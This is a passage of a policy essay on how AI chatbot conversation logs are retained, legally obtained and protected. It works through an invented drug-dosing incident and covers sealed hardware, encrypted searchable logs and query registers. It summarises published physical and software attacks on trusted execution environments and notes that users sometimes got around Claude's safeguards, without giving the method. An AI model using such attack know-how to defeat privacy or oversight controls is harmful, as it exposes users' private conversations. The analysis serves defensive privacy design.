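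The Supreme Court has not decided whether *Carpenter* protects AI conversations, so it is unclear how well a law requiring companies to store them would hold up in court. De Mello Barreto compares such a law to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report large ones. The Court upheld the Act in 1974 because it covered particular kinds of transaction, was clearly connected to fighting crime, and did not let the government see the records without legal process. A law could similarly make AI companies keep records of attempts to build biological weapons. But a conversation is much more intimate than a bank transfer, so de Mello Barreto thinks courts might demand stronger safeguards and reject a duty to record everything.

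A duty to report can also discourage a company from looking, as de Mello Barreto points out. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to search for it. Appeals courts have upheld this law partly for that reason, since a government-required search would raise Fourth Amendment problems. A company that wants to avoid finding such material could stop monitoring, or have the model run on users' own devices, where the company has no log.

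The rules are less settled when police don't have a suspect. Police use a geofence warrant to find every device that was near a place at a certain time, and a keyword warrant to find everyone who searched for a certain term, in a company's records. Both are searches for people, like question F. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Smith* that geofence warrants are unconstitutional because they search everyone's records to find a few. In 2025 another appeals court allowed evidence from a geofence warrant in *United States v. Chatrie*, but its judges didn't agree on a reason. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review *Chatrie*, and its ruling overrides both decisions.

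State courts have been more willing to accept evidence from keyword warrants. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), police investigating a fire that killed five people in Denver asked Google who had searched for the address. Colorado's Supreme Court recognised that people have a protected interest in their search histories, but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the lead opinion in Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary, unprotected internet searches. Neither case involved a chatbot, and a court might consider a long conversation more private than a few search terms or might apply the same reasoning to both.

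Google responded to geofence warrants by announcing in December 2023 that it would move people's location histories from its servers to their own devices. After such a change, a company has no central record of everyone's movements to search, however courts rule on the warrants. AI providers could similarly move conversations to users' devices, but they would then need users' help to investigate their models' mistakes.

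### Other people who can obtain the log

The copyright case between *The New York Times* and OpenAI shows how a dispute unrelated to users can change what happens to their conversations. The newspaper alleges that OpenAI copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT can reproduce them. OpenAI denies infringement and says training on published articles is fair use.

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order suspended this practice for most users, including people who had deleted a conversation to keep it private. The general duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

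In November 2025 the magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other publishers a sample of 20 million chats, after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search for the relevant ones and hand over only those. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, that OpenAI would remove identifying details, and that a court order restricted who could see the chats. These rulings decided what evidence the publishers could examine, not whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

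The publishers mainly wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, which OpenAI could in principle have answered with a count query, without showing anyone a conversation. But the publishers had no reason to trust a count from their opponent, and chats that did not copy any articles could also matter to the fair use argument. Without a trusted way to check such a count, a court may prefer to order the company to hand over the raw records. The safeguards also depend heavily on removing identifying details, which often fails when someone is determined to identify the author.

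Other cases involve one person's conversations. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. Chatbot conversations generally lack the legal confidentiality that protects what people tell a lawyer, doctor or therapist.

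In one case, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to addiction and mental health problems, which the companies denied. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history as evidence, including a private conversation in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a possible million-dollar settlement. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta. His lawyers said the messages had not affected the outcome.

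In a Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI that a user had repeatedly described plans to hurt an ex-girlfriend. Local police identified her and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years of probation.

OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and law enforcement in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but still very few for a service with so many users. TechSpot also reports that police often don't need to go through the company, because they can find conversations by searching someone's phone. Deletion by the provider therefore protects people much better from a search of the whole log than from an investigation of them personally.

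Contractors may also read conversations to improve a model. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a 404 Media investigation into an OpenAI project that pays people to rate ChatGPT's answers. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI says software removes personal information first, but warns in its documentation that the software can miss some. Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but says it does so only for users who have turned on a setting, and that it removes account identifiers.

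OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users about this, and pointed to a help page only after the article came out. Constantin argues that *EDPS v SRB* settles the legal question, because a company that collects people's data must tell them at the time who will receive it, whether or not the recipient can identify them. The ruling supports that duty, but it concerned a different organisation and does not establish that OpenAI's notice to its users was inadequate. Under the EDPB's draft, a contractor working on a company's behalf must treat the data as personal if the company can identify the users.

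Chat logs may also be put up for sale when a provider goes bankrupt. Character.AI ran a service on which people talked to fictional characters, often for companionship. In November 2026, the privacy group EPIC published a headline in its *AI Weekly* reporting that the chat logs of 20 million users had entered a bankruptcy sale. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, said bankruptcy lets a company "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". The headline does not show that any buyer has received the logs.

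Schroeder overstates this a little. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data, US bankruptcy law does not let the company sell that data unless a court appoints an ombudsman to examine the effect on customers and then approves the sale. The rule protects users much less when the policy allows a transfer to whoever buys the business, as many policies do. A user who trusted one company with years of conversations may then have to rely on the buyer's promises.

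### What each way of limiting retention loses

A provider can reduce all these risks by deleting conversations quickly. Suppose the provider in the dosing example deletes every conversation after four weeks. About 50 users a week received the dangerous advice in the first four weeks after the update, and the hospitalised user's complaint arrives six weeks after it. (The retention period and the date of the complaint are invented, like the rest of the case.)

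By then, the provider has deleted the first two weeks of conversations with the faulty version. Even a perfect search of the rest would find only about 100 of the 200 affected users, and the provider could not personally warn the others. The hospitalised user's conversation might be gone too. The log would also contain nothing from before the update, so the regulator could not answer question B. If the complaint had arrived two weeks later, no evidence would be left.

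Short retention can also benefit the provider by removing evidence of its mistakes. A regulator should therefore ask for the deletion schedule in advance and check that the provider applies it consistently. If the provider began deleting conversations faster after the first complaint, it would look more like destroying evidence than protecting users.

Another option is to keep the short default retention period but preserve relevant conversations as soon as someone reports an incident. US law lets the government ask communications companies to preserve existing records for 90 days, and to renew the request for another 90, while it obtains a court order. The AI Office's new power to order retention could work similarly in Europe. The Court of Justice has accepted a similar kind of quick preservation as an alternative to storing everyone's data.

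The order in the *New York Times* case covered most ChatGPT users because nobody knew in advance which outputs would be relevant. In the dosing example, the provider could preserve only conversations in which people asked the faulty version about medicines. If 300,000 users had done so (the same invented figure as before), the other 97% of users would stay on the normal deletion schedule. Such an order should also have an end date, and the provider should tell users that deletion may be delayed during an investigation.

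Preservation can't recover what the provider has already deleted, so it would save the conversations of the 100 affected users still in the log but not those of the first 100. It works best for sudden, obvious harm, such as a poisoning that sends someone to hospital within a day, and badly for harm that people may not notice for months, such as biased hiring advice or a false note planted in an agent's memory. A narrow order can also miss evidence if investigators guess wrongly about the cause. If the same update had made the model give bad advice about diets, an order limited to medicines would not save those conversations.

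The strictest design keeps only derived counts. A program checks each conversation as it happens, adds it to a few totals, and deletes the text. The provider might keep weekly counts of dangerous drug advice for each model version. If the provider also adds noise before storing the counts and discards the exact figures, a thief or someone with a court order can obtain only the noisy counts. Nobody could use these to answer question F, and years of them would reveal little about any one person if the provider set a suitable limit on the total ε.

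Under this design, the provider has to choose the categories before anything goes wrong, so a provider that never thought of drug doses would have no count of them. Without transcripts, it can't rerun a better classifier on old conversations or look at a sample to see whether the program classified conversations correctly. Even a low error rate could add more false cases than real ones, and nobody could tell them apart. To count each person only once, the provider would still need its sensitive list of users already counted.

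| Design | What remains six weeks after the update | What the regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all conversations after four weeks | Conversations of about 100 affected users, for up to two more weeks | The first 100 users and the figures from before the update |
| Delete after four weeks, but preserve relevant conversations when the complaint arrives | Conversations of the same 100 users, until the investigation ends | The same evidence, and anything outside the scope of the order |
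| Delete text immediately and keep only counts | Weekly totals for categories chosen in advance | The causes, the hospitalised user's conversation, the people to warn, and any way to check the totals |

These designs work better together. A provider could keep conversations for a few weeks, preserve a narrow set of them after a credible complaint, and keep noisy weekly counts for several years. In the dosing example, the counts would show that the problem began with the update and affected about 200 users, as long as drug advice was one of the categories. The preserved conversations would help explain the cause and let the provider send warnings directly to about 100 of those users. The provider would have to reach the rest through a public announcement.

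The length of the default period is a judgement about which harms matter most. Four weeks would be too short for an agent that manages people's money, where a planted instruction might not cause damage for months, but could be too long for a service that people use mainly to talk about suicide or abuse. Where the AI Act's six-month minimum applies, a provider has less choice, but it could still delete the parts of a conversation that aren't needed to trace how the system behaved.

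## Technical means of enforcing query rules

A provider can promise to release only noisy counts, refuse question F and delete old conversations, but users and regulators usually can't check whether it does. Some technical tools prevent anyone from breaking a rule alone, and others leave evidence when someone breaks one.

### Sealed processing

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts the memory a program uses, so the machine's operator can't read the data. It also issues an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key, so a user's device can check the program before sending any data.

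Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe how Google uses this hardware to study Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones:

1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it. The policy also sets the ε and δ they must use and how many times an upload may count towards a result.
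2. Before uploading, the phone checks that its encryption key came from a key service that runs in sealed hardware. It also checks that the service's software and the access policy appear in a public log, so Google can't secretly give one phone a weaker policy.
3. The key service releases the decryption key only to sealed programs that match the policy.
4. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, reads each transcript and labels it, for example as a reminder or a business meeting. The program resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next.
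5. Another sealed program adds up the labels, limits how much each upload can contribute, and adds noise.
6. The key service records that the program has used these uploads, and only then releases the key to the result.

Google's analysts see only the noisy totals. They can change the question the model answers as often as they like, because the noise hides any single upload whatever the question. The key service keeps its record of past uses together with the decryption keys, so restarting the service to clear the record would also destroy the keys.

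The system also has to withstand fake uploads, because it estimates its limit on contributions from the uploads themselves. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* describes an attacker who mixes one person's upload with 99 fakes, of which 82 belong to one category and 17 belong to two. The smallest limit that covered at least 83 of these 100 uploads would be one if the person's upload belonged to one category, and two if it also belonged to a second, embarrassing category. The attacker could therefore learn which was true from the limit. Adding noise to the estimate prevents this.

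Google has used the system, with ε = 1, on transcripts from Recorder users who turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. According to the technical paper, the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so the ε = 1 guarantee covers a whole user only if that person's phone uploads only once in the period concerned. Lagzdin and Ramage nevertheless describe it as a user-level guarantee. Google planned to make it one by regrouping uploads by user inside the sealed hardware.

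In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon says that the system is currently limited to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch and that memory and speed make larger models difficult to use. In the invented dosing example, a batch of 100,000 users would contain about two of the 200 who received the dangerous advice, too few to stand out from the noise. The provider could run 100 batches, with each user in only one, and add up the results. At ε = 1, the total would be accurate to about ±28 if a model that small could recognise a dangerous dose.

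The attestation covers only the sealed copy of the data. Recorder's transcripts start on the user's phone, but a chatbot provider normally receives conversations in readable form because its model has to answer them. The provider could run a sealed analysis and still keep an ordinary log of the same conversations. To rule this out, it would have to run the chatbot itself in sealed hardware, as Meta does for some AI features in WhatsApp.

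The access policy is also hard to change later, because each phone attaches it before uploading. If the policy allows only noisy totals, an official can't use the system to answer question F from old uploads, even with the provider's help. But the regulator can't use it for question D either, and nobody can warn the users in question E, unless the policy allowed these uses from the start.

### Weaknesses of the hardware

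Google's design assumes that the chipmaker and the provider don't work together. It also doesn't fully protect against side channels, which are clues such as a program's running time, the parts of memory it uses, or the length of an encrypted message.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to the machine. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on the latest type. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the TEE.fail attacker must control the operating system and fit a small device between a memory chip and its slot, which takes about three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can make an unsealed machine look sealed.

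AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its technology was not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Schneier on Security objects that this hardware is supposed to stop people with physical access. This objection is convincing for interaction logs, because the provider or its cloud company owns the machines and users want protection from both.

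Some newer attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) shows that someone who controls the software managing a cloud machine can read and change sealed memory, or forge attestations, on AMD's SEV-SNP. Google used this type of hardware for Recorder. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to extract data from SEV-SNP.

Other attacks exploit things that the hardware doesn't check. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a cheap device that makes a server's memory discard new data and keep the old. The processor can't verify that the encrypted data it reads is current. In principle, this might let an attacker restore an old record of how much privacy budget remained.

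An attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, who found that a device can verify a genuine server and still send its data to a different, compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's system for WhatsApp.

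Google expects researchers to find more weaknesses. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a second layer of protection, in which servers add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them individually. Small groups of users' devices hold the information needed to decrypt the total, so an attacker who broke into the sealed hardware would still find only encrypted contributions. But this method computes totals, and a model can't label text that the server never decrypts, so each user's device would have to decide whether a conversation contained dangerous advice and send only the encrypted label.

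### Encrypted logs and search keys

A provider can also encrypt the log so that investigators can open only the entries they have permission to search for. Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, in *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, proposed a way to do this in 2004. They built it for records of database queries, but it works for other logs:

1. The server encrypts each entry with a new random key.
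2. It chooses keywords for the entry, such as the account, the date and the topic. For each keyword, it locks up a copy of the entry's key so that only the search key for that word can release it.
3. It discards the original key.
4. An investigator asks an escrow agent, a trusted keyholder outside the server, for the search key to one word.
5. If the agent agrees, the investigator tries this search key on every entry. It opens the entries with that keyword and reveals nothing about the others.

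The method uses identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. The server can therefore encrypt entries without holding any secret, so an attacker who breaks into it can't read the entries already stored, but could still read or falsify new ones as they arrive. Investigators can't combine their search keys to create a key for another word, however many they have.

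In the dosing example, the agent could issue a search key for the hospitalised user's complaint number to answer question D, but refuse one for "overdose". *Time-scoped searching of encrypted audit logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) adds a date limit and a guarantee that the investigator receives every matching record. For question E, the agent could then limit a search for "drug dose" to the four weeks after the update.

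That search could still open conversations from up to 300,000 users, the hypothetical number who asked the faulty version about medicines. Waters and colleagues describe a variation in which the search key shows only which entries match, and the investigator must return to the agent to have any of them opened. The agent could approve a small sample first.

The server has to choose the keywords when it writes each entry, so nobody could later search for "dangerous advice" unless a program had already recognised it and added that label. Searching was also slow in 2004, taking 81 milliseconds per entry on a desktop computer, or about nine days for 10 million entries. Modern computers are much faster, and Waters and colleagues also describe an index that reduces the work.

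### Splitting the keys

The escrow agent in this design is very powerful because it can make a search key for any word. Several organisations can share this power by splitting the agent's master secret. Suppose the secret is 58 and the first keyholder receives a random number from 0 to 99, such as 83. The second then receives 75, because 83 + 75 = 158, which ends in 58. Neither keyholder can learn anything about the secret from their own number. Real secrets are far longer but can be split the same way.

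The keyholders don't even have to put the secret back together. In Waters and colleagues' method, the search key for a word *w* is

*d*(*w*) = *s* × *H*(*w*),

where *s* is the master secret and *H*(*w*) is a value that anyone can calculate from the word. If *s* = *s*₁ + *s*₂, then

*s*₁ × *H*(*w*) + *s*₂ × *H*(*w*) = *s* × *H*(*w*).

Each keyholder can approve the word and calculate its own part, and the investigator adds the parts together. An investigator who persuades only one keyholder gets nothing useful.

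Splitting a key also makes it easier to lose. The International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his share, so the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association decided to require only two of the three shares in future, which protects against one lost share but lets any two trustees decrypt the votes without the third.

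People can also approve requests without understanding them, and three keyholders who approve everything provide little more protection than one. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) observe that trustees in elections rarely have a clear idea of their responsibilities. A keyholder for an interaction log would have a harder job, because they would have to judge whether each search is justified.

### What search patterns reveal

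Someone who watches searches of an encrypted log may learn what it contains, even without being able to read it. In many newer systems, the storage server searches the log, which is faster than having the investigator test every entry. Whoever runs the server can then see which encrypted entries each search returns and when someone repeats a search.

This can be enough to identify the search terms. Words such as "overdose" and "hospital" often occur in the same conversation, so searches for them return many of the same files. An attacker who has similar, unencrypted text can measure which words tend to occur together and look for the same pattern among the searches. *Peekaboo, I See Your Queries* (Nie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified about 90% of search terms this way, even though its simulated attacker could watch only some of the time. Accuracy was about 50% when the attacker saw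 only the sizes of the returned files.

An employee at a storage company who worked out that a search was for "overdose" would also know which files matched. If those files carried account numbers, the employee could answer question F without decrypting any conversation.

The attack requires text that closely resembles the log, and such text may be hard to get. Damie, Leger and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the attacker's knowledge in inference attacks against Searchable Symmetric Encryption* that even a data breach does not always supply similar enough text. They also calculated that limiting a searchable index to 200 documents would keep the best attack they knew of below 5% accuracy on a well-known collection of company emails. Such a limit would be very awkward for a log with 10 million users.

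Waters and colleagues' original search tool largely avoids the problem because it retrieves every entry and tests each one itself. The storage server sends the same data whatever the investigator is looking for, but every search has to go through the whole log.

### Records that reveal tampering

Encryption doesn't stop a provider from rewriting an embarrassing entry before an investigator sees it, but a hash function makes such changes detectable. The function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint.

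In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. For a log with four entries, the provider calculates:

- *h*₁ = *H*(entry 1)
- *h*₂ = *H*(entry 2, *h*₁)
- *h*₃ = *H*(entry 3, *h*₂)
- *h*₄ = *H*(entry 4, *h*₃)

The provider then publishes *h*₄ in a place it can't edit, such as a newspaper. If it later alters the dose in entry 2, *h*₂ changes, and so do *h*₃ and *h*₄. Anyone who recalculates the chain will get a result that doesn't match the published fingerprint. But they need all four entries to do this, which is a problem when the entries are private conversations.

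A Merkle tree allows someone to check one entry without seeing the others. The provider first calculates a separate fingerprint for each entry, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and then combines them in pairs:

- *ab* = *H*(*a*, *b*)
- *cd* = *H*(*c*, *d*)
- root = *H*(*ab*, *cd*)

The provider publishes only the root. Suppose entry 3 is the hospitalised user's conversation. The provider gives the regulator that conversation and two fingerprints, *d* and *ab*. The regulator calculates the conversation's fingerprint, *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines *ab* with *cd* to get a root. If this matches the published root, the conversation is unchanged. With 10 million entries, the regulator would need only 24 fingerprints.

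The provider can also use the tree to show that it has only added entries. When the log contained just the first two entries, its published root was *ab*. The provider can now reveal *cd*, and anyone can check that *ab* and *cd* together give the new root.

Neither method shows that an entry was true when the provider wrote it, or that the provider recorded every conversation. If the provider never recorded the hospitalised user's conversation, the remaining entries would still form a valid tree. The provider can also change entries until it publishes a fingerprint that covers them.

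Receipts would help detect missing log entries. The user's app could receive a signed fingerprint of each conversation and later request proof that the log contained it. A provider that couldn't supply the proof would have to explain why. This works only if people's apps keep the receipts and check them, and an app made by the provider might not be the best one to trust to do this.

### Deleting entries without breaking the record

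A provider can keep a log that nobody can alter and still delete old conversations if it encrypts each conversation with a separate key and calculates the fingerprints from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the provider destroys the key. Nobody can then read the conversation, but the fingerprints still match. The provider can also delete the encrypted text and keep only its fingerprint.

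The fingerprint should not be computed directly from the readable text. Otherwise, someone who suspected that a colleague had typed a particular short question could compute its fingerprint and look for a match, even after the provider had deleted the question.

Separate keys also make it easier to preserve evidence. If one key covered a whole week of conversations, the provider could not keep the hospitalised user's conversation for an investigation without keeping everyone else's from that week.

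However, nobody can prove that the provider didn't copy a key before destroying it. Google's key service reduces this risk by keeping keys in sealed hardware and erasing them when they expire, but it relies on Google's own clock. Google has good reason to keep that clock accurate, because phones would refuse new keys as already expired if it were set far back, and the service would erase existing keys early if it were set far forward. Still, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* acknowledges that outsiders can't verify that deletion happens on schedule.

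### Registers of queries

The same kind of record can cover the questions people ask. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) compares this to a teenager leaving a sealed envelope at home that says where he is going. His parents can open it in an emergency, but he will know if they do.

Ryan replaces the envelope with a hardware device that holds the decryption key. An investigator must enter each request in a Merkle tree. The device decrypts the data only after receiving proof that the tree contains the request and that nobody has removed earlier requests. The tree can include a fingerprint of each encrypted conversation, so users can find out whether anyone opened theirs. It can instead show only how many conversations investigators opened.

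A dishonest operator could keep two registers, one for the device and a cleaner one for the public. To prevent this, the device regularly signs the root of the register it is using, together with something nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing value of a stock exchange. Users can then check that the device's register is current and matches the one they see.

The checks take little time. *Accountable Decryption made Formal* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that decrypted data in about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 entries in the register. But users still have to trust whoever made the device. Ryan suggests having it made by an international group of companies with reputations to protect.

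Some investigations have to stay secret for a while, because a suspect who reads the register might destroy evidence. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a register for such cases. They studied US court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Courts often seal these orders and sometimes forget to unseal them, so the users may never find out.

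Their system uses cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Nobody else can read what is inside, and the author can't change it later. It also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

1. A judge issues an order, posts a commitment to it on a public register, and states when the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to their request for data, with a proof that it matches the judge's order.
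3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, the public can ask the judge to open the commitment and can check that the order is the original one.

Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. If this register had been in use, the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching order. A company that checked the register would have had a clear reason to refuse to comply.

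Courts could also publish statistics without revealing individual cases. Each judge would split a number, such as how many orders they had issued to Google, into 12 random-looking parts and send one to each of 12 appeals courts. The appeals courts could calculate the national total together, but they could learn an individual judge's figure only if all 12 colluded. In a test with 1,000 simulated judges, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds.

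The register can't stop the police and a company from exchanging data without posting anything, in which case the public has nothing to check. Frankle and colleagues leave this problem to the courts, which could demand proof of registration before accepting the data as evidence. That would not deter an official who never intended to go to court. MIT CSAIL (2018) quoted a federal judge, Stephen Smith, who called the design a "proof of concept" and hoped that court administrators would adopt it.

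Even a sealed entry can reveal too much, because criminals in a quiet district might notice that a local judge had just approved an order. Frankle and colleagues suggest letting judges post on behalf of a larger region. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) adds an oversight board that receives every warrant the company accepts and learns whose data it covers, while the public sees less.

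A register for the dosing example could work similarly. Whoever approves the regulator's queries would post a commitment to each approval, and the regulator would have to prove that each query matched its approval. If the regulator had permission for question D but sent question F, the proof would fail. The text of a query should usually stay sealed, because a question like "Has this person ever discussed overdosing?" reveals a suspicion about someone even without an answer.

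### Which misuse each tool prevents

The tools protect against different people:

| Tool | Insider | Official with authority | Thief with a stolen login | Outsider with published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed processing | Stops ordinary staff, but perhaps not someone who controls the machine | Blocks uses that the access policy does not allow | Can run only approved programs | Depends on the noise |
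| Encrypted log with split keys | Stops a keyholder who acts alone | Must compel several keyholders | Needs several keyholders' shares | No protection |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Reveals later changes to the log | Reveals later changes to the log | Reveals later changes to the log | No protection |
| Register of queries | Leaves a record of each search | Leaves a record, unless the provider helps to avoid it | Leaves a record of each search | No protection |

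A provider could combine these methods, for example by letting a sealed program open conversations only after several keyholders have approved a registered query. But if an employee can export the readable log for routine maintenance, these controls don't stop them from searching the copy.

The tools also enforce bad rules as reliably as good ones. If the access policy allowed a program to list everyone who had ever discussed overdosing, the hardware would correctly attest that it was running that program. The keyholders could issue the search key, and the register would contain a valid proof that someone had approved the query. Ryan acknowledges this limit in his design, which ensures that users can detect decryption but does not specify who may request it, in what circumstances, or what they may do with the decrypted conversations.

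## Who should hold the log, approve queries and check their use

Technical tools enforce good and bad rules alike, so users depend on whoever sets the rules and decides which queries meet them. Running a query involves five powers: holding the log, writing the query, refusing it, seeing the answer, and checking afterwards how it was used. With all five, a provider could hide its own mistakes, and a government agency could surveil users by running any query it wanted.

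Several existing arrangements divide the powers to hold data, approve queries and check their use. Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations in a 2026 pilot. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from large online platforms. OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the medical records of most people in England without copying them. Air accident investigators take charge of an aircraft's recorders after a crash. The FBI searches messages that US intelligence agencies collect from foreigners' accounts, including messages to and from Americans.

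| Arrangement | Holds the data | Writes the question | Can refuse it | Sees the answer | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Anthropic | Researchers | Anthropic | Anthropic, then researchers and the public | Privacy specialists Anthropic chose |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | Researchers | A national regulator | Researchers | The regulator and the European Commission |
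| OpenSAFELY | Suppliers of doctors' software | Researchers | NHS England | Researchers, then the public | Anyone who reads the public log |
| Air accidents | Investigators | Investigators | Not the airline | Investigators, then the public in part | Courts and the public |
| FBI searches | The FBI | FBI staff | An FBI supervisor or lawyer | FBI staff | The Justice Department, a court and Congress |

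### Access on the provider's terms

The pilot's contracts with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR let Anthropic review their work on only four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Anthropic could not object to a finding just because it was embarrassing.

Anthropic's staff helped each research group put its questions into a form the system could run, and the group tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the questions. After the full run, staff read every description of a group of conversations before sharing any. They removed or edited 1.9% of the descriptions for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. These descriptions covered about 3–4% of the conversations in each study. The Oxford figure excludes a set of results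 that Anthropic withheld entirely because the question was badly worded. Staff kept most descriptions of misuse but cut those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

These terms gave the researchers real independence. Anthropic gave a reason for each cut, asked for corrections only to descriptions of the method, and published the same results the researchers received. But its own research team made the final decision on what to share. Anthropic also chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis, and left out business customers.

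The final decision would matter more in an investigation. In the invented dosing example, the 200 affected users are 0.002% of the provider's 10 million users. If a provider could withhold results covering 3% of users, it could hide an incident 1,500 times as large as this one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid a fault, but withholding only a low percentage of results could not reassure a regulator looking for something rare.

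The pilot was also slow. The partnerships started in February 2026, the conversations dated from April and May, and two of the three groups were still finishing their write-ups when Anthropic published its account in August. A regulator trying to protect 199 people from a dangerous dose could not wait six months. Anthropic says the work also took a lot of staff time and will be hard to expand as a result.

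### A legal right to data

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the company, decides whether a researcher gets access to data. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to public health. If the regulator approves the application, it tells the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, and must suggest an alternative. It can ask only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

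The Act has applied in full since February 2024, but researchers could not apply for non-public data under Article 40 until detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Most early evidence of how companies respond comes from a simpler duty in the same article, to let researchers study public posts. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made even this too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research.

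Companies would probably resist harder over private conversations, and with better reason. Article 40 also covers only platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a chatbot is not automatically included. It exists for research, so a regulator that urgently needed to know why a model was giving wrong doses would need a different power.

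### Sending the question to the data

The detailed rules for Article 40 allow a regulator to make researchers work in a secure environment instead of taking a copy of the data. Statistical agencies often judge such environments by the Five Safes, a framework from the UK's Office for National Statistics. Its five criteria are whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the people are trustworthy, whether the setting prevents misuse, whether the data is more detailed than necessary, and whether the results are safe to release. Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, trained researchers might work with very detailed records if they can't take anything away until someone has checked it.

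OpenSAFELY is a strict version of this. Researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built it in 2020 to study COVID-19:

1. A researcher writes a program and tests it on artificial records.
2. If NHS England has approved the project, the program runs inside the data centres of the companies that already store family doctors' records.
3. Trained checkers look for small numbers and other risks before any results leave.
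4. A public website lists every run, and the programs become public too.

This need not be slow. The team began in March 2020 and in May released a study of 17 million adults, although emergency rules on health data made the quick start possible.

The same division of work would suit questions A and B. The regulator would write the instructions for detecting dangerous drug advice and test them on artificial conversations. The provider would run them, perhaps in sealed hardware that proves the provider did not change them, and the regulator would never handle the log. Publishing the instructions would let pharmacists and other outsiders point out mistakes.

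A chat log is harder to search than medical records, though. Doctors' systems store diagnoses and prescriptions as standard codes, so a program that works on artificial records will usually work on real ones. Anthropic's partners found that questions that worked on WildChat could give misleading results on Claude conversations. Someone inside the provider therefore has to compare a sample of the results with the real conversations. The public list would have to leave out the text of any query that names a person.

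### Investigators with legal powers

Under international aviation rules, accident investigations exist only to prevent further accidents and must not assign blame. Investigators take the recorders and decide what to examine. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts but do not lead the investigation. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board from publishing cockpit audio, though it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. Courts can't use the board's reports as evidence in claims for damages. These limits make it easier for companies and crews to cooperate.

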